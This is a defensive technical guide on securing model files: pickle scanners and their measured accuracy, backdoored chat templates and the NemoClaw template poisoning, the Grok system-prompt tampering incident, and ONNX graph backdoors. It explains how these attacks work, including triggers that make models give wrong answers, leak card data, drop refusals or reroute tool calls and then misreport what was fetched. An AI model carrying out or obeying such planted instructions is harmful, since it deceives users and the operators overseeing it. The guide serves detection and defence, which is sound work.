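A function's name is often weak evidence of malicious code, because harmless files can use the same function. For example, many YOLO image-recognition models use `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use it too, so scanners that flag it also flag harmless models.

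A scanner also has to find the instructions before it can check them. Model files often contain pickle data that is compressed or stored inside archives. If a scanner opens a file differently from the program that will load it, the scanner may examine the wrong part or nothing at all.

### How well the scanners perform

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested ModelScan 0.8.8, PickleScan 1.0.4, Fickling 0.1.11 and ModelAudit 0.2.45. They used a public set of 84 malicious and 252 clean files, plus 41 malicious models they had found on Hugging Face in spring 2026. Qin and colleagues tested three of these scanners on a separate benchmark with 959 clean files.

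| Scanner | Caught, of 84 malicious test files | Wrongly flagged, of 252 clean files | Caught, of 41 models found on Hugging Face | Wrongly flagged by Qin and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) | 12 (29%) | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) | 23 (56%) | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) | 33 (80%) | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) | 38 (93%) | not tested |

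ModelScan and PickleScan did much worse on the models from Hugging Face than on the test files. Their lists lacked some functions that these models used, such as ones that open network connections, and neither scanner could read some of the compressed formats. ModelAudit missed three files, all of which it never finished scanning, so a deployment script should treat an unfinished scan as a failure.

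PickleScan's false positive rate differs between the two studies mostly because the clean files differ. Many of Qin and colleagues' files came from a group for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, and PickleScan wrongly flagged 23% of that group. Qin and colleagues also left out files that a scanner couldn't read. This affects ModelScan most, because it couldn't read about a fifth of their benchmark.

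Results for Fickling differ more widely. Ali and Case found that it missed nearly all of the malicious test files because it couldn't parse PyTorch's archives, whereas Qin and colleagues found that it missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it could scan. In both studies it flagged almost every clean file, so with default settings it can't tell malicious models from clean ones.

Ali and Case found the 41 malicious models with ModelShield, their own program, which runs each model in isolation and monitors its effects on the machine. Any malicious model that ModelShield missed is absent from that sample. To look for misses, they ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together the scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection found that only 8 were malicious, or about 70 false alarms for every malicious model. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. It raised no false alarms on the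 252 clean test files but caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones, partly because many of those only printed a message or were otherwise harmless. ModelShield also has to execute the file, which static analysis avoids.

Ali and Case also ran the scanners on 29 published ways of disguising malicious files. ModelAudit caught 19, Fickling 18, PickleScan 14 and ModelScan 9. Four of the 29 abused legitimate TensorFlow operations. ModelScan and ModelAudit flagged some of these, but they gave the same warnings for clean models that used the same operations, so Ali and Case didn't count those warnings as detections.

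Two of the models that Ali and Case found would have looked suspicious if checked against their descriptions. One was described as a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weight file was 10.2 kilobytes. When loaded, it gave a remote attacker control of the machine. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. The other was presented as a LoRA adapter, but it collected information about the machine and sent it to outside addresses. It did this as soon as a program loaded it, whereas a backdoored adapter of the kind Red Hat tested acts only when it receives a confidential prompt.

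Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, is designed to assess how a file uses a function. It opens the file with the normal loading program, so it finds the same pickle data as the loader would. It then steps through the instructions, replacing each risky import or call with a placeholder. It passes the relevant steps, on average 404 out of 2,995, to a language model, which classifies whether they look like ordinary loading. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in the benchmark and wrongly flagged about 7 of the 959 clean ones (0.7%).

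These results are much better than those of the older scanners, but Qin and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and the results depend on the language model DITTO uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly mild demonstrations of an attack. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker can also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still caught the attack in one preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would catch a determined attacker.

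### What Hugging Face's labels mean

Casey and colleagues reported that Hugging Face had flagged only 5,137 of 13,466 files in unsafe formats (38%), mainly because its scanner looked only for pickle. This 2024 figure measures the scanner's coverage of file formats, since most of the unflagged files could have carried code but weren't malicious.

By 2025 Hugging Face had added scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog to its own. Digregorio and colleagues tested the combination by uploading six files that exploited flaws they had found in Keras and in Skops, a library for saving models. The flaws had been public for several weeks. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and never reached a verdict on another. It labelled the two Skops files "Safe", although none of the scanners supported that format. The researchers also uploaded four harmless Keras models. Hugging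 Face labelled two of them "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold custom code, although the code did nothing.

More recent results suggest that an "Unsafe" label on a popular model is often a false alarm. In popular new repositories, Qin and colleagues found 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. They inspected all of them by hand and found nothing malicious.

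The IT department can avoid most of these errors by refusing all pickle files. It can tell whether a weight file is valid safetensors from the file's structure, without guessing at anyone's intentions. The check should read the start of the file rather than the extension, because anyone can rename a pickle file, and it should cover adapters as well as the base model. A missing safetensors file should also stop the deployment, because vLLM would otherwise fall back on the older PyTorch format. If a publisher offers only pickle, the department can load the file once on an isolated machine with `weights_only` turned on, save the weights as safetensors and record the hash of the new file.

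## Chat templates and system prompts

A chat template is a small program, so a firm that refuses every pickle file still accepts code with each model it downloads. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, let a malicious template run commands on the computer. Running templates in isolation solves that problem, but Fogel and colleagues point out that a fully patched server is still exposed to templates that use only ordinary template functions to give the model instructions.

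### How a template builds the model's input

A language model reads one continuous text and has no built-in notion of who wrote which part. Programs such as the office assistant keep a conversation as a list of messages, each with some content and a role: system, user or assistant. The system message, or system prompt, holds the operator's instructions, and developers train models to give it priority over what users write. The template joins the messages and puts special tokens between them, in the arrangement the model saw in training. A simple template does this:

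```
for each message in the list:
    write OPEN, the message's role and a line break
    write the message's content and CLOSE
write OPEN and the word "assistant"
```

OPEN and CLOSE stand for the special tokens that begin and end a turn, which differ between model families. When someone asks the office assistant for a letter to the landlord, the staff's program sends the firm's instructions and the request as two messages. The template puts each message between OPEN and CLOSE, then opens a turn for the assistant, and the model continues from there.

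Most real templates use the Jinja2 templating language and can run to hundreds of lines because they also format images, tool descriptions and the model's earlier reasoning.

The server runs the template on every request, after the client program sends its messages and before the model processes them. One line added inside the template's loop can therefore add a sentence to the model's input every time, even though the weights and the user's message are unchanged. Restarting the server doesn't remove the sentence, because the server loads the same template again. A filter that checks users' messages for malicious instructions doesn't catch it either, because the template adds it later.

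### Backdoored templates in eighteen models

Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. When the user's message contained the trigger phrase "please answer precisely", which a real user might well type, the altered template inserted an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers tested each model with the original and altered templates, with and without the trigger, using 500 factual questions for each of the four combinations.

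Accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average, but the drop varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 97% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B fell only from 90% to 68%. The wrong answers were fluent and confident. For example, one model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia. In the other combinations, accuracy stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the baseline on average, and the largest deviation was 6 points, for GPT-OSS-20B. Without the trigger, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so it cannot affect the answer.

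In another test, the inserted instruction told the model to include the attacker's web address in its answer. The models did so in 90% of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a comment that web browsers don't display, and 67% when it was encoded. They never did so unless both the backdoor and the trigger were present.

Larger models were often easier to exploit. With the trigger present, the four Llama models, from smallest to largest, answered 19%, 10%, 7% and 0.2% of questions correctly. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully also follow planted ones more faithfully, but they don't claim to have shown that one causes the other.

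Switching to another server program gives no protection. The team repeated the tests on three models with llama.cpp, vLLM, SGLang and Ollama, an open-source program for running models on one's own computer. Results from the other three programs differed from llama.cpp's by less than 5% on average. This is expected because all four programs run the template before they start their own calculations.

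Fogel and colleagues also tested agents, which are models that act by calling other programs. They used two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and counted how often the agents carried out the attacker's action.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template but no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 61% | 83% | 4% |
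| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 16% | 7% |

On AgentDojo, no model's rate exceeded 0.8% without the trigger. GPT-OSS-20B reached 15% on the other benchmark, but this is not evidence of the backdoor, because the model chose the attacker's tool 17% of the time even with the original template. Qwen3-8B's low rates are weak evidence that it resists the attack. On AgentDojo it rarely refused the planted instruction, and it usually failed to carry it out because it overlooked the instruction while reasoning or ran out of tokens.

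The benchmarks' own defences had little effect because they scan for malicious text in web pages, e-mails and tool descriptions. One reduced Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

The trigger can come from a web page the agent reads, not only from the user. In one demonstration, a shopping agent's template reacted to words that appear on any checkout page. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the customer's invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three runs that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing to the server.

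Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of the altered models to Hugging Face. The platform scanned for malware, unsafe pickle files and other known dangers in model files, and raised no warning for the model whose result the team recorded. Such scanners look for code that attacks the machine, but the backdoor was text with ordinary template logic. The team later removed the models. It had reported the problem in June 2025, before publishing. Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its platform, and LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

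### The NemoClaw case

Fogel and colleagues describe an attacker who changes a template before the user downloads it. In August 2026, researchers showed that an attacker could also change a template already in use.

NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*. It isolates the agent and can use Ollama to run the model on the developer's own machine. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) explains that Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but NemoClaw made it accept them from anywhere so that the isolated agent could reach it. This also disabled one of Ollama's protections against requests from web pages. A malicious page open in the developer's browser could then use a known trick with domain names to send commands to Ollama,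 which requires no password.

Itach and Luz used this access to add an instruction to the model's template. The altered template appended the instruction to every system message and handled markers and tools as the original did, so everything else worked as before. In their demonstration, they sent the agent the same prompt before and after the attack, and the second answer contained the marker text they had planted.

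They had considered planting a system prompt instead, which Ollama also lets people store with a model. That would have worked on someone chatting with the model directly through Ollama, but not on the OpenClaw agent. According to Ollama's API documentation, a system message sent with a request overrides the stored one, and OpenClaw sends its own with every request. The chat template processes whatever the client sends, so the instruction planted in it reached the model attached to OpenClaw's own instructions.

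The places where a system prompt can come from therefore need separate checks:

| Where the instruction is | When it reaches the model | Where a defender can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The client program | on every request from that program | the program's code or settings |
| Ollama's stored system prompt | only if the client sends none | the model's details in Ollama |
| A default in the template | usually only if the client sends none | the template |
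| Text that the template adds to every system message | whenever there is a system message | the template |

According to Itach and Luz, the model's name, size, metadata and capabilities appear unchanged after the attack. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* adds that the attack leaves no identifiable anomaly in conversation or system logs. But Ollama returns the altered template to any program that requests the model's details, and the command `ollama show --modelfile` prints it. A client can therefore detect the change by requesting the template and comparing it with a saved copy, though not if it only sends messages. Itach and Luz's statement that the client "cannot detect or prevent" the change is too strong.

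NVIDIA released a fix on 25 August 2026 for the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, and rates its severity 8.1 out of 10. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), NVIDIA lists NemoClaw for Linux up to 0.0.25 as affected. An August 2026 article in The Hacker News says the exposure is in the option that runs Ollama on a Windows host, so a firm with either setup should upgrade. NSFOCUS knew of no real attacks when the researchers disclosed the flaw. Upgrading fixes the flaw but probably doesn't repair a template that somebody has already altered, so a firm that ran an affected version should also read its templates.

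### Which hashes change when the template changes

Ollama also shows a short ID for each model. Its documentation indicates that the ID changes with the template, in which case the ID would have revealed the NemoClaw attack.

Ollama's *manifest* (2025) describes how the program stores a model as separate files called layers, one of which is the template. A manifest lists each layer's type, size and hash. Ollama's source documentation defines a model's digest as the digest of this manifest, and `ollama list` shows the first 12 characters of that digest as the model's ID. Changing the template therefore changes its hash, the manifest and the ID, but not the hash of the weights. This follows from the format, but Itach and Luz don't report the IDs from before and after their attack. The list also shows when each model was last modified, which should be another clue.

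A model's total size is a poor guide to whether its chat template has been tampered with. A Hugging Face forum thread, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, reproduces the manifest of a model whose weights take up 9,656,494,368 bytes and whose template takes up 159. Ollama's listing rounds sizes to a tenth of a gigabyte, so even a very long planted instruction wouldn't show up there.

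Other hashes differ in whether they cover the template:

| What the defender hashes | Does the hash change with the template? |
|---|---|
| Safetensors weight files | no |
| Every file in the model folder | yes |
| A whole GGUF file | yes |
| Only the tensors in a GGUF file | no |
| Ollama's weights layer | no |
| Ollama's manifest (the source of the ID) | yes |

The llama.cpp tool *gguf-hash* computes a hash for each tensor and one for all the model's tensors together. A defender can use these hashes to find which weights have changed, but will miss an altered template if they rely only on the hashes or on a signature that covers only the weights.

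Even a matching hash of the whole model file doesn't confirm which template is in use if the server loads its template from somewhere else. Llama.cpp's server has a launch option for this, which Fogel and colleagues used in the shopping demonstration. The firm has to hash the template the server applies and record the launch options with it.

A changed ID isn't proof of an attack, because a routine update can also change it. In Ollama, a name such as `llama3.1:8b` refers to whatever version the publisher currently offers, and publishers sometimes issue corrected versions under the same name, according to a tutorial by the hosting company centron. The manifest can help narrow down the cause. If only the template layer has a new hash, somebody has changed the template but not the weights, and the firm can review the template by reading it, since it is short.

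### Comparing, parsing and searching templates

The simplest check is to compare the template with the publisher's. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and compares their hashes. If the hashes differ, it shows the added and removed lines and calculates how similar the two texts are. A planted condition appears among the added lines, even if the attacker has disguised its purpose. The reference copy must come from the same revision in the original publisher's repository, since publishers update templates too.

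Comparing templates finds every difference, including harmless ones. Many firms add their own instructions to a template, so Fogel and colleagues consider the false positive rate too high for large-scale checks to be practical. The office assistant has only one template, so the firm can compare it with the copy it approved.

Line-by-line comparison also fails when the two templates are in different languages. Ollama uses Go's template language, so a model whose original template is in Jinja2 needs a new one. In the forum thread, a user who had noticed several popular copies of Google's Gemma 4 behaving oddly found that their Ollama templates were much shorter than the ones inside the GGUF files. A reply suggests that Hugging Face's conversion step had substituted a generic template, which would lose the model's formats for tools, images and reasoning. The change was not an attack, but it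 altered the models' answers, and a hash of the weights would not have revealed it.

Another check is to look for conditions in the template that depend on what a message contains. A program can parse the template into its loops, conditions and printed strings, then list the conditions that compare a message with a fixed phrase. A text search for the word "content" isn't enough, because every template has to print the messages' content. Conditions on a message's *role* are ordinary, since templates have to treat system and user messages differently, but a condition that looks for "please answer precisely" in the user's message is unusual.

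A parser that flags conditions on content would also flag some legitimate templates. Templates for reasoning models may search for the marker that ends the reasoning in an earlier reply so they can leave out the old reasoning. Fogel and colleagues wrote a protective template that removes any role markers a user has typed and labels the user's text as untrusted.

The last check is to extract the fixed text that the template can output, discard the markers and role names, and read what is left. Even in legitimate templates, this text often contains instructions. Many publishers include a default such as "You are a helpful assistant" so the model has a role when the operator provides none. Templates that support tools usually tell the model which functions it may call and how to format a request.

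The table below shows the three checks applied by hand to seven templates. The password example comes from *Trust at Inference Time*, by James Hodgkinson of the software company Splunk. The default instruction in that example tells the model to include a particular password whenever a user asks for login code.

| Template | Differs from the publisher's | Condition on a message's content | Fixed instructions | Malicious |
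|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's original with a default role | no | no | yes | no |
| Same template with a misplaced marker corrected | yes | no | yes | no |
| Short substitute for Gemma 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| Fogel and colleagues' protective template | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fogel and colleagues' backdoor | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| NemoClaw attack | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Hodgkinson's password example | yes | no | yes | yes |

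Comparison with the publisher's copy flags all three malicious templates, but also three of the four harmless ones. Parsing for conditions misses two of the malicious templates. The NemoClaw attack acted on every request, so it needed no condition, and the password example puts its condition in the English instruction to the model rather than in the template's code. Searching for fixed instructions finds all three malicious templates, but a person still has to read the text to tell a planted password from a harmless default instruction. Seven hand-picked examples are not enough to estimate error rates.

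Fogel and colleagues propose a scanner that combines these signs. It would flag a template that loops through the messages, tests the user's text for a particular string and then adds text to the system message, especially if the added text gives orders, contains a web address or tells the model to hide something. They write that it would have caught both poisoned files in their evaluation, but they report no false positive rate on ordinary templates. The scanner would have missed the NemoClaw template, which doesn't test the user's text. An attacker who expects such a scanner can encode the trigger phrase or split the condition across several blocks, though encoded text in a template is itself suspicious and worth investigating.

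The IT department can also run the template without running the model. It gives the approved and deployed templates the same sample messages and compares their output, which works even if the two are written in different languages. One sample conversation is enough to expose the NemoClaw change, because the output contains a sentence that nobody sent. A triggered backdoor appears only if a sample contains the trigger. If the parser finds a condition that looks for a fixed phrase, the department can put that phrase in a sample message and read what the template adds. The department should run these tests in isolation, since the suspect template is still a program.

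### Splunk's survey of public templates

Hodgkinson looked for malicious templates among the GGUF models on Hugging Face. In January 2026 the site listed 156,838 such models, with about 219,000 model files from more than 2,500 accounts. Hodgkinson used a program to download only the first 20 megabytes or so of each file, enough to read the template and other metadata. Removing duplicates and what Hodgkinson calls structural noise left about 1,200 entries, and further grouping left roughly 50 unique chat templates for a person to inspect.

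Hodgkinson found no malicious template among them. The main warning sign was a mismatch between the template shown in the repository's metadata and the one inside the GGUF file, which the server applies. Mismatches generally had ordinary explanations, such as a different style or a template written for another server program. The check produced only false alarms in this sample, though Hodgkinson doesn't say how many. Five templates for tool use contained fixed instructions, all harmless explanations of how to format a request.

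Hodgkinson's conclusion that attackers don't yet seem to be exploiting templates is probably right for the most common templates, but the survey may have missed rare ones. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates, about sixty times as many as Hodgkinson inspected, though they covered far more files and may have counted every small variation as a separate template. A backdoor of fewer than ten lines is also a small variation, so a survey that groups similar templates could put a poisoned copy with its clean original. A more reliable survey would compare each converted model's template with the original publisher's and have someone read every difference.

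### System prompts and the Grok incident

The office assistant's system prompt is in the staff's program, outside the model's folder, so a signature on the model doesn't cover it. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change the assistant's behaviour with a sentence of plain English. An incident at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, shows that this can happen even at a company that reviews its prompts.

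In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, it did so even when a user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours. More than a day later, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's internal policies.

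xAI already had a review process for changes to prompts, and somebody had circumvented it. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that xAI didn't disclose who. It was at least the second such case that year. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls that in February Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and that an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt.

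xAI promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review, to set up a team that would monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. These measures and ordinary version control detect different things:

- **Review** can catch a harmful or careless change before it goes live, but only if every change passes through it. The servers should therefore refuse any prompt that doesn't come from the reviewed copy. A rule that employees are merely expected to follow wouldn't have stopped the change in May.
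- **Version control** records who changed the approved copy, when, and what they changed. If someone edits the prompt directly on the server, the record shows nothing. A program that regularly compares the live prompt with the approved copy would find the difference, without having to judge whether the new text is harmful. Had xAI run one every few minutes, it could have had an alert long before the public saw many strange replies.
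- **Publication** lets outsiders read the prompt and object to it. They can't tell from the published file whether the servers use the same text, so publication alone would not reveal a change like the one in May. Outsiders would have to notice it from Grok's answers, as they did.

A prompt can also cause harm when nobody has tampered with it. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to produce toxic content. If xAI had approved the directive, a comparison with the approved copy of the prompt would have found no difference. Reviewers could have read the directive and still not foreseen its effect, so a changed prompt also needs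 behavioural testing.

The firm can keep the office assistant's system prompt in one version-controlled file, require a second person to approve each change, and have the staff's program read the prompt only from that file. With every request, the program can also record the prompt's hash, and the server can record the template's hash. If the assistant then sends a strange e-mail, the IT department can find out which versions of the prompt and template were in use at the time.

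## Unexpected tensors, layers and graph operations

A model's structure consists of its layers, their sizes and the calculations that connect them. It is easier to check than its weights because a person can read it as a list. Some file formats store more of the structure than others.

Safetensors and GGUF files each have a header that lists their tensors, and the GGUF header also gives the number of tensors. For both formats, the server program, such as vLLM or llama.cpp, defines the operations, so an added tensor has no effect unless that program uses it.

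An ONNX file contains the model's operations as well as its weights. Microsoft's *Graphs and IR* describes its main parts: inputs, outputs, nodes and initializers. A node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and an initializer is a constant tensor, usually a block of weights. Each node's inputs and outputs have names, and two nodes are connected if an output of one has the same name as an input of the other. TensorFlow, CoreML and OpenVINO also have formats that store a graph.

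### Comparing two lists of tensors

The firm can get the publisher's tensor list without downloading the weights. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how to do this for a safetensors file with two small requests, one for the header's length and one for the header itself.

If the publisher's files are no longer available, the firm can work out the list of expected tensors from the published architecture. Suppose each of the 32 layers in the office assistant's base model has nine tensors. Outside the layers, the model has an embedding table with one row for each token it can read, a final scaling vector, and an output layer with one row for each token it can write. The file should therefore contain 32 × 9 + 3 = 291 tensors.

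The comparison goes from coarse to fine:

1. Count the tensors and the numbers they contain.
2. Look for names that appear in only one list, which indicate added, missing or renamed parts.
3. Compare the shapes of tensors that appear in both lists.
4. Compare their number types.

Here is what the IT department might find in a copy from a mirror site:

| | Publisher's list | Mirror's list |
|---|---|---|
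| `embed_tokens.weight` | 32,000 × 4,096 | 32,001 × 4,096 |
| `layers.20.self_attn.o_proj.weight` | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| `layers.20.self_attn.o_proj.bias` | absent | 4,096 |
| `lm_head.weight` (the output layer) | 32,000 × 4,096 | 32,000 × 4,096 |
| Tensors in total | 291 | 292 |
| Numbers in total | 6,738,415,616 | 6,738,423,808 |

Both totals round to 6.74 billion and the file is only about 16 kilobytes larger, so the department has to compare exact figures.

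The added tensor is a bias, a fixed set of numbers that the server adds to a layer's output on every request. It could shift the model's answers in a constant direction, but only if the server's code uses it. Some loading programs ignore unexpected tensors, and others stop with an error. The department should check which its server does, and whether someone has also edited `config.json` to turn biases on.

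The changed shape lets the model read one more token than the original can. People who fine-tune models often add a padding token, but they usually lengthen the output layer too. This copy can read the new token but never write it, which would suit a trigger. The tokenizer shows which text produces the new token.

Published parameter counts are too imprecise for this check. GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, but Hugging Face lists 137,022,720 numbers in its file. The extra numbers are fixed tables, one for each of the 12 layers, that stop a token from using later ones. Each table has 1,024 × 1,024 entries because GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens. Comparing the model with the publisher's own file avoids this false alarm. Differences in number type are also often harmless, since people who quantize models may keep some tensors at higher precision.

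The safetensors format requires tensors to fill the data part of the file with no gaps, so nobody can hide other data between them. The format also forbids two tensors with the same name, but according to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, not every program enforces this. If the checking program read one copy and the server loaded the other, the check would cover the wrong tensor, so the checking program should reject files with duplicate names.

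If the department doesn't know which model to compare with, it can use a tool such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that the kit compares the architecture, tokenizer and weights of two models to check whether they share an origin.

A model's weights can differ from the reference even when its tensor list matches. The backdoor that Fogel and colleagues put in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's fusion parameters altered six tensors but kept their names and shapes. Merging an adapter also leaves the list unchanged. Detecting these changes requires comparing hashes or weight values.

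### Reading the operations

With an ONNX file, the defender makes the same comparison for the initializers, then compares the nodes and their connections. A program can count the nodes of each type and trace the connections by name from the model's input to its output. Free viewers such as Netron draw the graph, but this helps less with language models than with small models because a language model can have thousands of nodes.

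Two features of the ONNX format can hide an addition from a simple checker. A conditional operation contains its branches as smaller graphs. ONNX's *Introduction to the IR* explains that these are stored in the node's attributes, so a program that lists only the top-level graph will miss them. A constant can also be stored in a node instead of the initializer list, so a checker that reads only initializers will miss it.

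ONNX provides a validator, but it checks only that a file follows the specification. A graph with a backdoor can follow the specification perfectly.

The equivalent check for the office assistant on vLLM compares the installed program and any code from the model's repository with the approved versions.

### ShadowLogic

In *ShadowLogic*, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by editing only its graph. They added operations that check the input for a trigger and replace the model's normal result when the trigger is present. All three work for HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner for model files.

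They demonstrated this on three models. ResNet, which labels photographs, labelled all eleven test pictures as a tench (a fish) when they had a red square in the corner, and labelled the same pictures correctly without it. YOLO, which finds objects in video, stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was also in view. Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, printed a fixed sentence in response to a trigger word.

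The team's later paper, *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025), measured a more harmful effect in edited ONNX versions of Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 3B. When a prompt began with the trigger word, the added operations shifted the model's internal state away from the pattern associated with refusing. The original models complied with none of the harmful requests in a public benchmark, while the edited Phi-3 complied with 62% and the edited Llama with 70%.

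Response time rose by only 1.2%, about 5 milliseconds, which few operators would notice. Schulz and colleagues write that ordinary answers looked the same as before, but they report no test scores for ordinary tasks, so the evidence that the attack works is stronger than the evidence that it has no side effects.

Hashing the weights doesn't reveal a change to the graph that leaves the original weights in place. It is easy to hash only the weights of a large model. mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* notes that the underlying file format is limited to two gigabytes, so larger models keep their weights in separate files. A defender who hashes only those files will get the approved values even if someone has rewritten the small file that contains the graph.

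The backdoor also survives format conversion and further training, which might be expected to remove it. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, put one in a small image model that detects people, and it still worked after conversion to ONNX and then to NVIDIA's TensorRT format. They also compared it with a backdoor planted by training on mislabelled pictures. After further training on clean pictures, the graph backdoor still worked on 100% of pictures with the trigger, while the other backdoor's success rate fell from 74% to 36%, the same as the original model's error rate without a backdoor. This was one small model with a short training run, but the result makes sense because training adjusts weights and leaves operations in place.

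### A backdoor in tool calls

*Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes an ONNX version of Microsoft's Phi-4 whose tampered graph rerouted web addresses in tool calls. The added operations acted whenever the model began to write a web address inside a tool call, so no user had to type a trigger. They put the attacker's server address in front of the real one. That server recorded the request and passed it on, so the user received the right page and a normal reply.

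In a second demonstration, the attacker's server added a hidden instruction to the page it returned. The user had asked which address the model had fetched, and the model gave the original address. Asking a suspect model what it did therefore can't replace logging its requests. Divyanshu doesn't report how often either attack succeeded.

The file contained several traces that a defender could find without running it:

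- a conditional operation with two branches, placed just before the model's output;
- operations that write to fixed positions in the model's cache, its working record of the conversation;
- the attacker's address, stored as a list of token numbers.

The last trace is easy to check for. A program can collect every short list of whole numbers in the graph, convert each one to text with the model's tokenizer and print the results for someone to read. An attacker could disguise such a list, but this check would have exposed this one.

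Divyanshu writes that HiddenLayer's ModelScanner (unrelated to Protect AI's ModelScan) detects the technique. The article gives no false positive rate, and detecting an example made by HiddenLayer itself is weak evidence that the scanner would detect other people's attacks.

An attacker can also make the added logic resemble a model's normal operations, so that a search for suspicious patterns misses it. Stricter search rules would flag more clean models, since ordinary exported language models can contain conditional operations too. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that inspecting a graph catches obvious additions but often misses disguised ones. A full comparison with a trusted graph doesn't depend on what the addition looks like, because any extra operation is a difference.

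### Hashing a graph that tools rewrite

Schulz and colleagues propose three defences based on such comparisons. Publishers and users would hash or sign the whole graph, so that changing any operation or connection invalidates the signature. The community would keep a public registry of hashes for trusted releases. Companies that frequently redeploy models would automatically compare each new graph with a stored one and have a person review the differences.

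These measures would work well for a file that nobody is supposed to change. The difficulty is that ordinary tools change graphs all the time to make models faster. Here is a small piece of a graph in three versions:

```
approved     MatMul → Add → Softmax
optimized    Gemm → Softmax
tampered     MatMul → Add → Where → Softmax
```

MatMul multiplies by a weight matrix, Add adds a bias, and Softmax turns the results into probabilities. An optimized version of this graph can replace MatMul and Add with Gemm, which does both in one operation and gives the same answers apart from rounding. A tampered version can add Where, which chooses between two values according to a condition and so can change the answers. A hash comparison flags both versions, so it can't distinguish optimization from tampering.

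The ONNX Optimizer, the standard tool for optimizing ONNX graphs, has 47 transformations. *DiTOX* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) tested it on 130 public models. The optimizer crashed or produced an invalid file for 12 of them (9.2%). For another 34 (26%), mostly image models, the optimized model gave different outputs from the original; language models were largely unaffected. Ordinary optimization can therefore change a model's behaviour as well as its hash, so neither change proves tampering.

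A public registry would need a separate entry for every combination of export program, version and optimization settings, or it would reject many untampered copies. Such a registry seems practical for files publishers release, but not for the many copies that others convert. As with quantized copies, a firm that needs an ONNX version of the office assistant can make its own from verified weights, using fixed versions of the export and optimization tools.

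When two models' hashes don't match, a comparison tool can show where the files differ. PyPI's *Diff your ONNXs* documents DiffONNX, a free program that compares the nodes, connections and initializers of two ONNX files. It also gives similarity scores between 0 and 1, but these are a poor test for tampering, since a few added operations among thousands would probably lower them very little. The documentation advises against simplifying the files before comparing them, because simplification renames and removes nodes, which makes the two graphs harder to match.

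### Comparing graphs by what they calculate

Some researchers are building tools that ignore harmless rewriting and ask whether two graphs calculate the same thing. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compared the versions of the same models in Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM. Their tool, Emerge, works as follows:

1. It runs both versions on the same input and records the intermediate results.
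2. It matches the weights, even if one version stores a matrix with its rows and columns swapped.
3. Where both versions apply the same operation to matching inputs, it treats the outputs as matching.
4. Where different operations give the same result, it proposes a rule that the two are interchangeable. It tries to prove the rule with a solver, or tests it on random inputs if the operations are too complicated.
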